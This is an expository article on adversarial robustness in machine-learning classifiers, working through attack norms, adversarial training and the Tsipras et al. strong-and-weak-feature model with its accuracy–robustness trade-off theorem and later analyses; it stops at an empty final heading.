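# Strong and weak features in adversarial robustness: the model of Tsipras et al. and its high-dimensional analyses

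## Adversarial attacks, linear classifiers and adversarial training

A machine-learning classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of several classes. It is adversarially robust if its answers stay correct when someone slightly changes the input to cause a mistake. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way are usually not robust. One explanation is based on the features in the data, which are measurable properties of an input that help to predict its label, the correct class. A strong feature still predicts the label after an attacker has changed it, while a weak feature carries some information about the label that the attacker can override. A classifier that combines many weak features may be very accurate on ordinary inputs but fail on almost all altered ones.

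*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a small mathematical model of this situation, with one strong feature and many weak ones. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) analyses a later model in which features come in blocks. Both models depend on a few definitions and one formula about linear classifiers.

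### Adversarial examples and the attack budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a barely perceptible change to an image can make a deep neural network misclassify it. They found such changes by maximising the network's prediction error. The same change could also mislead a second network trained on different images. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

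Linear classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression, a linear model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the test images. Shifting every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, each in the most damaging direction, raised the error rate to 99%, although a person can still read the altered digits.

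A mathematical treatment has to fix which changes count as small. Write the input as a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), where d is the dimension, and write δ for the change the attacker adds. The attack budget ε is the largest size of δ that the rules allow, and a norm measures the size. Two norms matter most here:

- The ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest coordinate in absolute value. A budget of 0.01 lets the attacker move every coordinate by up to 0.01, all at the same time.
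- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²). A budget of 0.01 caps the length of the whole change.

Both roughly approximate the requirement that a change be too small for a person to notice. Researchers have also studied rotations and smooth distortions of images, and Tsipras and colleagues remark that the right set of changes depends on the domain.

Many small changes to an input can add up to a large change in a linear classifier's score. Suppose an input has 10,000 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score is a weighted sum of them with weights of +0.01 or −0.01. Over ordinary inputs, the score has a standard deviation of 1. If an attacker moves every coordinate by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score, each move lowers it by 0.0001, and together they lower it by 1, or one standard deviation. Moves of the same size with random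 signs would mostly cancel and shift the score by about 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general size of the attack's effect as ε·m·n, where ε is the size of the change to each coordinate, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of coordinates. The effect therefore grows with the dimension while the ℓ∞ norm of the change stays at ε.

A similar result holds for the ℓ2 norm. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, note that flipping the output of a linear classifier with random weights takes a change of length about ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input and d is its number of coordinates. With 10,000 coordinates, that is about one per cent of the input's length. They prove that convolutional networks, a standard design for images, also have adversarial examples at this scale when their weights are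 random, and that a single step along the gradient finds one. The theorem assumes a constant number of layers and smooth activation functions. Because these networks are untrained, weak features in the data cannot be the only source of adversarial examples.

### Standard, robust and boundary error

Each input has a label y, equal to +1 or −1. The standard error of a classifier is the share of unaltered test inputs it misclassifies. Its robust error is the share it misclassifies when the attacker alters each input in the worst way the budget allows. Standard and robust accuracy are the corresponding shares it classifies correctly.

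Leaving the input alone is always within the budget, so every input that the classifier already gets wrong counts towards the robust error too. The rest of the robust error comes from inputs that the classifier gets right, but that lie close enough to its decision boundary, the surface where its answer switches, for an attack to push them across. The share of these inputs is the boundary error. Therefore

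robust error = standard error + boundary error.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced the boundary error and the identity that Tanner and colleagues write as E_adv = E_gen + E_bnd. It calls the standard error the "natural error".

A toy example from Zhang and colleagues shows how much standard error and boundary error can differ. Inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between −1 and +1 on stripes of width ε. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has a standard error of 0. An attacker with budget ε can move any input into a neighbouring stripe, so the classifier's boundary error and robust error are both 100%. A classifier that always outputs +1 has a standard error of 50% and a boundary error of 0, so its robust error is 50%, lower than that of the first classifier.

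The example is somewhat unfair to the informed classifier. After the attack, the input lies in a stripe with the other label, so the informed classifier's answer is correct. Robust error still counts it as a mistake because it compares every answer with the label the input had before the attack. This convention is harmless for imperceptible changes to photographs, but in an abstract model one has to check whether the attack has changed the true label as well as the classifier's answer.

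### What an attack does to a linear classifier

A linear classifier has one weight for each coordinate of the input x. It computes the score w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d and outputs +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. For an input with true label y, the margin is y w·x. The margin is positive when the output is right and negative when it is wrong, and its absolute value is the score's distance from zero. Doubling all the weights doubles every margin without changing any output, so a margin is meaningful only relative to the size of w.

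After an attack the margin is

y w·(x + δ) = y w·x + y w·δ.

The attacker has no influence on the first term and wants the second to be as negative as possible.

Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker can choose the change to each coordinate independently. The strongest attack moves each coordinate i by the full ε against the sign of y wᵢ, which reduces the margin by ε|wᵢ|. The total reduction is ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), or ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights.

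When the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is at most ε, the strongest attack on a linear classifier is δ = −yε w/‖w‖₂, which moves the input a distance ε parallel to the weight vector, in the direction that lowers the margin. This reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₂, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality no allowed perturbation reduces it more.

Tanner and colleagues use a third kind of budget, which lets the attacker reach further in some directions than in others. The perturbation δ must satisfy √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) ≤ ε, where Σ is a positive definite matrix. The attacker can move a coordinate further when its diagonal entry in Σ is larger. Substituting δ = Σ^(1/2)u turns the constraint into an ℓ2 budget on u and the weights into Σ^(1/2)w, so the loss of margin is ε√(wᵀΣw). When Σ is the identity matrix, this is the ℓ2 case.

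All three results are instances of a single formula. Every norm has a dual norm, which *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines as the largest value of |w·δ| over all δ of norm at most 1. Writing ‖w‖* for the dual of the attacker's norm, the margin after the worst attack is

y w·x − ε‖w‖*.

The dual norm for an ℓp attack is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1 and ℓ2 is its own dual.

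For an example small enough to check by hand, let w = (2, −1, 2), x = (1, 1, 0.5) and y = +1. The margin is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. With a budget of ε = 0.5, the three attacks have the following effects.

| Attack | Dual norm of w | Worst change δ | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 | (−1/2, 1/2, −1/2) | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| ℓ2 | √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3 | (−1/3, 1/6, −1/3) | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
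| Σ with diagonal (1/4, 1, 1/2) | √(1 + 1 + 2) = 2 | (−1/8, 1/4, −1/4) | 2 − 1 = 1 |

Only the ℓ∞ attack changes the classifier's prediction. It also allows the largest perturbations for a given ε. Changing each of three coordinates by 0.5 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.87, so equal values of ε do not mean equally strong attacks in different norms.

The damage an ℓ∞ attack does to the margin depends strongly on how the weights are spread. The vector (3, 0, 0) has the same ℓ2 norm as w, but its ℓ1 norm is 3 instead of 5, so the same attack reduces its margin by only 1.5. The gap grows with dimension. A weight vector with ℓ2 norm 1 has an ℓ1 norm of 1 if all the weight is on one coordinate, and of √d if it is spread evenly, which is 100 for d = 10,000. A classifier that pools many weak features has its weight spread over many coordinates.

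The formula also lets all three errors be written in terms of the margin. A linear classifier errs on an unaltered input when the margin is below 0, and on an attacked input when the margin is below ε‖w‖*. The boundary error is the probability that the margin falls between these two values. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, state that some change within the budget flips the model's prediction on an input x exactly when ε‖w‖* is at least |w·x|. Equivalently, ε must be at least |w·x|/‖w‖*, which is the distance from x to the decision boundary in the attacker's norm.

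### Adversarial training

Ordinary training chooses the weights that minimise an average loss over n labelled examples. For a linear classifier the loss is usually a decreasing function of the margin, such as the logistic loss ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)) at margin t. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst altered version of each example instead:

minimise over w the average of max ℓ(y w·(x + δ)), where the maximum runs over all δ of norm at most ε_t.

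Here ε_t is the budget assumed in training. The budget used in testing, ε_g, may differ from it.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave this problem its standard form for neural networks. The inner maximisation finds the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the network against it. The inner maximisation has no exact formula for a neural network, so they approximated it by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and moves the result back inside the budget if it has left. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their networks kept an accuracy of more than 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR10's small colour photographs. A better search might have found more damaging changes and lowered these figures.

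Linear classifiers do not have this difficulty. The loss decreases with the margin, so the most damaging change is the one that lowers the margin most, and the dual-norm formula already gives it. The training problem becomes

minimise over w the average of ℓ(y w·x − ε_t‖w‖*).

This is ordinary training with a shifted margin. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, derive it for every ℓp attack. Tanner and colleagues derive it for attacks shaped by a matrix, using one matrix for training (the defence matrix) and another for testing (the attack matrix). They also divide the margins by √d and add a penalty on large weights, but neither change affects the argument. If the loss is convex, the shifted problem is also convex, so standard algorithms can find its global minimum.

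The shift acts somewhat like a penalty on large weights, but it is applied inside the loss. In the example above, the logistic loss is 0.13 without an attack, 0.47 under the ℓ2 attack and 0.97 under the ℓ∞ attack. Doubling the weights raises the shifted margin from 0.5 to 1 under the ℓ2 attack, which reduces the loss, but lowers it from −0.5 to −1 under the ℓ∞ attack, which increases the loss. Scaling up the weights therefore helps only if the margin already exceeds the shift, whereas an ordinary ℓ1 penalty always grows with the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues made this point for logistic regression and saw a similar difference in practice when they trained a neural network to classify digits. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well, while an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network with more than 5% error on its own training set.

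They also tested whether training on random noise could replace training on adversarial examples. A network trained on images with random changes of ±ε in each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples. For the same kind of network, adversarial training reduced this error from 89.4% to 17.9%. Both measurements used a one-step attack, which is weaker than the multi-step attack of Mądry and colleagues, so the 17.9% probably understates the error under a stronger attack.

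### Teachers, students and the proportional limit

The shifted problem gives the training objective, but how accurate and robust the resulting weights are depends on the data. A common way to study this is the teacher-student setting, which Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015), in *Statistical physics of inference*, trace back to work on the perceptron, an early linear classifier. The teacher is a fixed rule that generates the labels, for instance y = sign(w₀·x) for some weight vector w₀, perhaps with noise. The student is the classifier fitted to the labelled examples without access to w₀. Because the theorist knows the true rule, they can calculate exactly how far the student is from it. Other models, including those used by Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi and by Tsipras and colleagues, have no teacher. They draw the label first, then draw the input around a centre that depends on the label.

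Most theorists assume Gaussian inputs and linear rules. The scores w·x and w₀·x are then also Gaussian, and the error rates depend on the student's d weights only through a few summary numbers, such as the angle between student and teacher.

Classical statistics keeps d fixed and lets the number of samples n grow, so the uncertainty from limited data vanishes. In the proportional limit, n and d both grow without bound while their ratio α = n/d stays fixed. Limited data still matters in this limit, but the errors converge to values that can be calculated. A finite ratio is realistic for some practical problems. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) gives the example of MNIST, where 60,000 images suffice to train a network with 25,450 parameters, a ratio of about 2.4. The attack budget must also scale with d. If the weight vector has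 length 1 and is spread over many coordinates, an ℓ∞ budget must shrink like 1/√d, or the shift it causes will far exceed every margin.

Researchers are still studying how far results for Gaussian data apply to other data. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, acknowledge that assuming Gaussian data is restrictive, but justify it with universality results, theorems under which non-Gaussian data produce the same errors as Gaussian data. Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, found that training errors on three image datasets followed the Gaussian formula when the images were randomly transformed and the labels came from a random teacher. Real labels follow the formula less reliably. In the same work, even a small correlation between the teacher's weights and the centres of the clusters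 in the data broke the agreement. Mai and Liao (2024), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, show that universality can also fail when the features that carry information about the class are not Gaussian within each class. The strong feature in the 2018 model is non-Gaussian in this way, since it takes only the values +1 and −1.

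## One strong feature and many weak ones: the 2018 model

Adversarial training often lowers a network's standard accuracy. In 2018 it was unclear whether the training methods caused the loss or whether the data made some loss unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which the loss is unavoidable. No classifier for this problem has both a standard accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy of 95%, although some classifiers achieve one or the other.

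### The distribution

Each example consists of a label y and d + 1 features:

- The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
- The strong feature x₁ equals y with probability p and −y with probability 1 − p, where p is at least 0.5.
- The weak features x₂, …, x_{d+1} each follow a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

The features are independent given the label. The constant η is of order 1/√d, so when d is large, a single weak feature has almost the same distribution in both classes. Tsipras and colleagues call x₁ a robust feature and the others non-robust. Their usual example has p = 0.95, which they describe as fairly arbitrary.

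With d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and p = 0.95, the sign of x₁ matches the label 95% of the time. The sign of one weak feature matches it with probability Φ(0.03), or 51.2%, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The average of all 10,000 weak features still has mean 0.03y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01, because independent noise mostly cancels. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label with probability Φ(3), or 99.87%.

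For general d and η, this probability is Φ(η√d). Setting η = 3/√d therefore keeps it at 99.87% for any number of weak features, even though each one becomes less informative as d grows.

The best possible classifier uses both sources of information. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the odds in favour of y = +1 is

x₁ ln(p/(1 − p)) + 2η(x₂ + … + x_{d+1}),

which in the example is 2.94 x₁ plus 600 times the average of the weak features. The second term is typically about 18 in size, so x₁ affects the output only when the average happens to lie close to zero. This classifier has a standard accuracy of 99.95%, and no other does better on unaltered inputs.

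### The effect of an ℓ∞ attack

The average is a linear classifier with weight 1/d on every weak feature. Its weights have an ℓ1 norm of 1, so by the dual-norm formula an ℓ∞ attack with budget ε lowers its margin by exactly ε. The margin then has mean η − ε and standard deviation 1/√d, and the accuracy after the attack is

Φ(√d(η − ε)).

The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so no change smaller than 1 can reverse its sign. The classifier that outputs the sign of x₁ therefore keeps its 95% accuracy for every ε below 1.

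| Budget ε | Accuracy of the average | Accuracy of x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.0136 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.13% | 95% |

Under attack, the average is a better classifier than x₁ up to a budget of about 0.0136, and x₁ is better beyond that. At ε = η = 0.03 the attacker removes all the average's information about the label, and at ε = 2η = 0.06 the average is wrong as often as it was right without an attack. A change of 0.06 is small compared with the standard deviation of a weak feature, which is 1, and the distance between the two values of x₁, which is 2.

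The mean of y times a feature measures how well that feature agrees with the label on average. Before the attack, this mean is 0.90 for x₁ and 0.03 for a weak feature. An attack of size 0.06 lowers both means by 0.06, to 0.84 and −0.03, so only the weak features now point to the wrong class on average.

### The trade-off theorem

So far this concerns two particular classifiers. Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues covers all of them, linear or not: if a classifier has a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ, then its robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of at least 2η is at most

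δp/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% standard accuracy has at most 76%. Robust accuracy falls to zero as standard accuracy approaches 100%.

The proof uses only one attack, which subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature and leaves x₁ unchanged. This moves the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so the weak features have exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label.

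Let A be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature is right (x₁ = y), and B its error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature is wrong (x₁ = −y). Inputs with x₁ = y make up a share p of the data, so

standard error = pA + (1 − p)B.

Now consider an attacked input with y = +1 and x₁ = +1. Its weak features look like those of class −1. To the classifier it is indistinguishable from an unaltered input with label −1 and a wrong strong feature. On those unaltered inputs, −1 is the correct output. On the attacked ones the classifier outputs −1 just as often, but there −1 is a mistake. Averaged over the two labels, its accuracy on attacked inputs with x₁ = y is therefore B, the rate at which it used to be wrong. By the same argument its accuracy on attacked inputs with x₁ = −y is A, which gives

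accuracy under this attack = pB + (1 − p)A.

Since p is at least 1/2, 1 − p is no larger than p²/(1 − p). Replacing the factor 1 − p in front of A by this larger number gives

pB + (1 − p)A ≤ [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − p)B + pA] ≤ δp/(1 − p),

because the second square bracket is the standard error, which is at most δ. The worst attack within the budget does at least as much damage as this one, so the bound also holds for robust accuracy.

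A classifier with 99% accuracy errs on only 1% of inputs, while the strong feature x₁ is wrong on 5%. The classifier must therefore get at least four fifths of that 5% right, which it can do only by following the weak features against x₁. After the attack, the 95% of inputs where x₁ is right look just like those where it is wrong. The classifier again follows the weak features and now misclassifies at least four fifths of them. If it made no errors before the attack when x₁ was right, its accuracy under attack is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. The attacker can reverse any information that the classifier draws from the weak features to correct x₁.

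Because the attack is the same for every classifier, the attacker does not need to know the classifier's weights. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this may help explain Szegedy and colleagues' observation that adversarial examples made for one network often cause errors in another.

The bound is tight at δ = 1 − p, where it equals p and the classifier that uses only x₁ has standard and robust accuracy p. No classifier has robust accuracy above p, because robust accuracy cannot exceed either the standard accuracy or the accuracy under the attack, and these two add up to 1 + (2p − 1)(B − A), which is at most 2p.

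The bound is also nearly tight between the extremes. Suppose a classifier uses x₁ on a randomly chosen fifth of inputs and the average on the rest. In the numerical example, its standard accuracy is 98.9% and its robust accuracy at ε = 0.06 is 19.1%. The theorem limits robust accuracy to about 21% at that standard accuracy.

### Why more data does not help

The proof doesn't refer to a training set, so the theorem applies to any rule that maps inputs to labels. This includes the best possible classifier above, which can be written down only with full knowledge of the distribution. That classifier has a standard error of 0.053%, so its robust accuracy is at most about 1%. Shifting the weak features by 0.06 reduces its accuracy to 0.58%. Training for standard accuracy therefore approaches a less robust classifier as the amount of data grows.

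This distinguishes the model from problems in which robustness only requires more data. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) describes one such problem, a Gaussian model in which a single example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, while a robust one takes on the order of √d examples.

### Does the attack change the true label?

The proof works because attacked inputs have the same distribution as inputs from the other class. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, regard this as a reason to doubt the trade-off. They count an altered input as an adversarial example only if its original label remains the most probable one under the data distribution, and the attack in the proof usually violates this condition. For example, suppose an input with y = +1 and x₁ = +1 has weak features that average −0.03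 after the attack. Under the distribution, the odds that its label is −1 are about 3.5 million to one, so someone who knew the distribution but not about the attack would be right to answer −1.

Stutz and colleagues illustrate the point with a single weak feature, p = 0.9 and η = 3. The attack moves the weak feature by 6, and an ℓ∞ attacker with that budget could also reverse x₁, so their small version has no strong feature under the full budget. With η = 3/√d, the required budget of 2η falls below 1 only when d is greater than 36, so the contrast between strong and weak features requires more than 36 weak ones. The objection still holds in high dimension, as the odds above show. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) repeats it for a version with 100 weak features and η = 0.3.

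Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the label means. If it records a fact about an object, such as which animal was in front of the camera, altering the measurements does not change it, so comparing the output with the original label is reasonable. If the label is whatever the distribution makes most probable given the features, the attacker has changed it. Stutz and colleagues accept that other definitions of robustness may lead to other conclusions. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, argue more generally that the size of the permitted change should vary from place to place with the data distribution.

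### The strong feature must be imperfect

If p were 1, x₁ alone would give perfect standard and robust accuracy, so there would be no trade-off. For p below 1, the trade-off affects only accuracies above p. Cagnetta and colleagues use p = 0.9, for which 99% standard accuracy implies at most 9% robust accuracy. With p = 0.99, a classifier can reach 99% standard and robust accuracy by using x₁. The bound then becomes severe only at higher standard accuracies, such as 99.9%, which implies at most 9.9% robust accuracy. Robustness never requires giving up more than 1 − p in standard accuracy, or five percentage points in the main example, but pursuing those last points reduces robust accuracy by much more.

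Assuming p < 1 amounts to assuming that no classifier is both highly accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with a common belief that people classify standard datasets accurately and robustly. They reply that people score lower than machine-learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, current models may still get part of their accuracy from such features.

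The tradeoff between accuracy and robustness also requires the classes to overlap. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proves that if inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is 100% accurate under every attack of size r. In the 2018 model the distance between the classes is zero, since any values of the weak features can occur with either label.

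This overlap would be hard to detect from a sample, however. Two random inputs with 10,000 weak features typically differ by more than 5 in at least one of those features, whereas the theorem of Yang and colleagues requires a gap of only 0.12 for a budget of 0.06. The classes in a dataset drawn from the 2018 model would therefore appear widely separated, even though no classifier is both accurate and robust on the distribution. Yang and colleagues measured such gaps in image datasets, and they accept that these measurements do not establish perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution.

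### The weak features must be nearly independent

Averaging works only if the noise in different features cancels. Suppose that, given the label, every pair of weak features had a correlation of 0.01. With 10,000 features, the standard deviation of the average would be about 0.1 instead of 0.01, and its accuracy would drop from 99.87% to 61.7%. Adding more features would barely help, because the shared part of the noise does not average out.

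The theorem would still hold if the weak features were correlated. Its proof requires only that a shift of 2η turns the weak features of one class into those of the other, and that x₁ is independent of the weak features given the label. The weak features need not be Gaussian either. But with a correlation of 0.01 between them, the theorem would imply almost nothing, since the best classifier would hardly improve on the 95% accuracy that x₁ gives alone. The near-independence of the weak features makes the highly accurate but fragile classifier possible.

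### The attacker's norm decides which feature is strong

Whether a feature is strong depends on which changes are permitted. In the numerical example, moving all the weak features from one class to the other takes a change of size 0.06 in the ℓ∞ norm, 6 in the ℓ2 norm and 600 in the ℓ1 norm. Reversing x₁ from +1 to −1 takes a change of size 2 in each of these norms. So x₁ is much harder to reverse than the weak features under ℓ∞, but easier under ℓ2 and ℓ1.

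This changes the ranking of the two simple classifiers. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, an attacker can reverse the sign of x₁ on every input, so the classifier based on x₁ has a robust accuracy of zero. The same budget lowers the accuracy of the classifier based on the average only to Φ(3 − 1.5), or 93.3%.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, turn this observation into a theorem. They consider two attackers on the 2018 distribution, one with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η and one with an ℓ1 budget of 2. Any classifier's error rates against the two average at least 50%, which is the error rate of a classifier that always gives the same answer. The reasoning is similar to that behind Theorem 2.1. The ℓ∞ attacker can reverse the weak features, and the ℓ1 attacker can reverse the strong feature, x₁. An input of class +1 with reversed weak features has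 the same distribution as an input of class −1 with a reversed strong feature, so a classifier cannot label both correctly.

They also arrange the features on a grid, make x₁ Gaussian, and find a similar conflict between robustness to ℓ∞ attacks and robustness to small rotations or shifts of an image. A rotation can move the strong feature to another position, where the classifier cannot distinguish it from the weak ones.

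### Does the scaling build in the result?

The role of the norm leads to the objection that, with enough weak features, an ℓ∞ attacker with any fixed budget ε > 0 can move an input all the way from one class to the other. The two class means differ by 2η in each weak feature, so the Euclidean distance between them is 2η√d, which is always 6 when η = 3/√d. The attacker can move every weak feature by ε, for a total Euclidean distance of ε√d, which grows without limit as d increases. The figures for ε = 0.06 are as follows.

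| Weak features d | η | Distance between class means | Length of the attack | Accuracy of the average after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 6 | 0.6 | 99.2% |
| 2,500 | 0.06 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 6 | 6 | 0.13% |
| 40,000 | 0.015 | 6 | 12 | practically 0% |

On this view, the fragility of the average has little to do with learning. It arises because the distance between the classes stays fixed while the attacker can move inputs farther as d grows. Under a fixed ℓ2 budget the effect disappears, since the accuracy of the average is then Φ(3 − ε) at every d.

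The usual reply is that ℓ∞ attacks were not invented for this model. Tsipras and colleagues describe norm-bounded changes as the most common choice and a standard benchmark. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a study of medical scans, still names ℓ2 and ℓ∞ as the common choices. If attackers can make many small changes at once, a classifier that pools many features has to withstand them, whatever their combined Euclidean length.

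This reply justifies the attacker's norm but not the choice to let η shrink as features are added. Under attack, the average of the weak features has accuracy Φ(√d(η − ε)), so each additional feature lowers the accuracy when η is below ε and raises it when η is above ε. With η = 0.1 and the same budget of 0.06, for example, the average of 10,000 features would keep an accuracy of 99.997%. The growth of the attack's length with √d therefore makes the outcome more extreme, but its direction depends on whether η exceeds ε. The model sets η = 3/√d, so η falls below any fixed budget once there are enough features. Real data need not behave this way, and Tramèr and Boneh caution that distributions like this one are much simpler than real data and need not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. The model applies to a real dataset only to the extent that much of the information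 about the label lies in features that are individually weaker than the attack budget.

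## What standard and adversarial training learn in the 2018 model

The trade-off theorem limits every classifier for the 2018 distribution, but which classifier a training method finds depends on the loss it minimises. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for one common linear method, minimising the ordinary loss gives a classifier with almost no robust accuracy, while minimising the adversarial loss gives one that uses only the strong feature x₁.

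### Why an accurate classifier follows the weak features

Because the features are independent given the label, Bayes' rule implies that each one adds its own term to the log-odds that y = +1. The term is the logarithm of the ratio of the feature value's likelihood under y = +1 to its likelihood under y = −1. For x₁, this is ln(p/(1 − p)) if x₁ = +1 and −ln(p/(1 − p)) if x₁ = −1. For a weak feature with value xᵢ, the two normal densities are proportional to exp(−(xᵢ − η)²/2) and exp(−(xᵢ + η)²/2), and the logarithm of their ratio is 2ηxᵢ. Adding these terms gives the best possible classifier described above.

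It helps to pool the weak features into a single variable z, their sum divided by √d, which has mean η√d·y and standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and p = 0.95, z has mean 3y and the log-odds are

2.94 x₁ + 6z.

The weight on x₁ is 49 times the weight on any one weak feature, which is 2η = 0.06. But x₁ can override the combined weak features only when z lies between −0.49 and 0.49, and z is usually near 3 or −3. The override changes the prediction on about 0.13% of inputs. On most of these x₁ is right, so accuracy rises from 99.87% with the weak features alone to 99.95%.

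Logistic regression models the log-odds as a weighted sum of the features, so with unlimited data from this distribution it learns exactly these weights. Their ℓ1 norm is about 603, so an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.06 shifts the log-odds by about 36 towards the wrong class. The weak features typically contribute only 18 towards the correct class.

### Standard training of a support vector machine

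Theorem 2.2 of Tsipras and colleagues concerns the soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss. This loss is max(0, 1 − m) at margin m, so it is zero once the margin reaches 1. Training minimises

the average of max(0, 1 − y w·x) + (λ/2)‖w‖₂²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The average runs over the whole distribution, as if the data were unlimited, and λ is such that the best weight vector has length 1. The theorem assumes η ≥ 4/√d and p ≤ 0.975. Its proof takes η = 4/√d, so that z has mean 4y, and has three steps.

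All weak features get the same weight. If two of them had different weights, swapping those weights would leave the loss unchanged, because the two features have the same distribution. The hinge loss is convex, so averaging the original and swapped weight vectors would not raise it. The averaged vector would also be shorter and incur a smaller penalty, so the original vector could not have been optimal. The classifier's score therefore has the form w₁x₁ + vz, with w₁² + v² = 1.

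Second, v is at least 1/√2. If it were smaller, x₁ would have the larger weight. The weak features would then often fail to make up for x₁ on the share 1 − p of inputs where it is wrong, and these inputs alone would add more than 0.016(1 − p) to the average hinge loss. Putting all the weight on z gives an average loss below 0.0004, which is smaller when p ≤ 0.975, so a classifier with v < 1/√2 cannot minimize the average loss. The limit of 0.975 comes from this comparison, since 0.016 × 0.025 = 0.0004.

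Third, the classifier's output depends almost entirely on z. Since w₁ is no larger than v, the output has the sign of z whenever |z| > 1. On unaltered inputs, z has the correct sign and |z| > 1 with probability Φ(3), or 99.87%. An attacker with a budget of 2η moves the mean of z from 4y to −4y, so z then has the wrong sign and |z| > 1 with the same probability. Standard accuracy is therefore above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%.

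The running example has η = 3/√d, which is slightly too small for the theorem, and the comparison in the second step no longer proves the conclusion. Minimising the hinge loss numerically over weight vectors of length 1 shows that the conclusion still holds. The best weights are roughly 0.45 on x₁ and 0.9 on z, nearly the same ratio as in the Bayes rule, and the standard accuracy is again about 99.95%. Tsipras and colleagues note that they chose the support vector machine and the constant 0.975 only for mathematical convenience, and that the proof adapts to other methods such as logistic regression.

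### Adversarial training drops the weak features

With the dual-norm formula, the adversarial version of the same training problem is to minimise

the average of max(0, 1 − y w·x + ε‖w‖₁) + (λ/2)‖w‖₂².

A weak feature with a positive weight wᵢ adds wᵢ(ε − yxᵢ) to the expression inside the maximum. This term is random, and its mean, wᵢ(ε − η), is zero or positive when ε is at least η. In that case the feature does not lower the expression on average. The noise around the mean cannot lower the average loss either, by Jensen's inequality, because the hinge loss is convex and the noise is independent of the other features. Setting wᵢ to zero therefore never raises the average loss, and it always reduces the penalty. A negative weight is worse, because it adds to the loss even without an attack.

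The optimal classifier thus gives every weak feature zero weight and outputs the sign of x₁. Its standard and robust accuracy are both p for any test budget below 1. Tsipras and colleagues state this result for budgets of at least 2η, but the argument requires only ε ≥ η. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves it without assuming Gaussian features. The proof assumes only that the features are independent given the label and that each has opposite means in the two classes.

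In the running example with a budget of 0.06, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy from 99.95% to 95% and raises robust accuracy from under 1% to 95%.

### The cut-off rule

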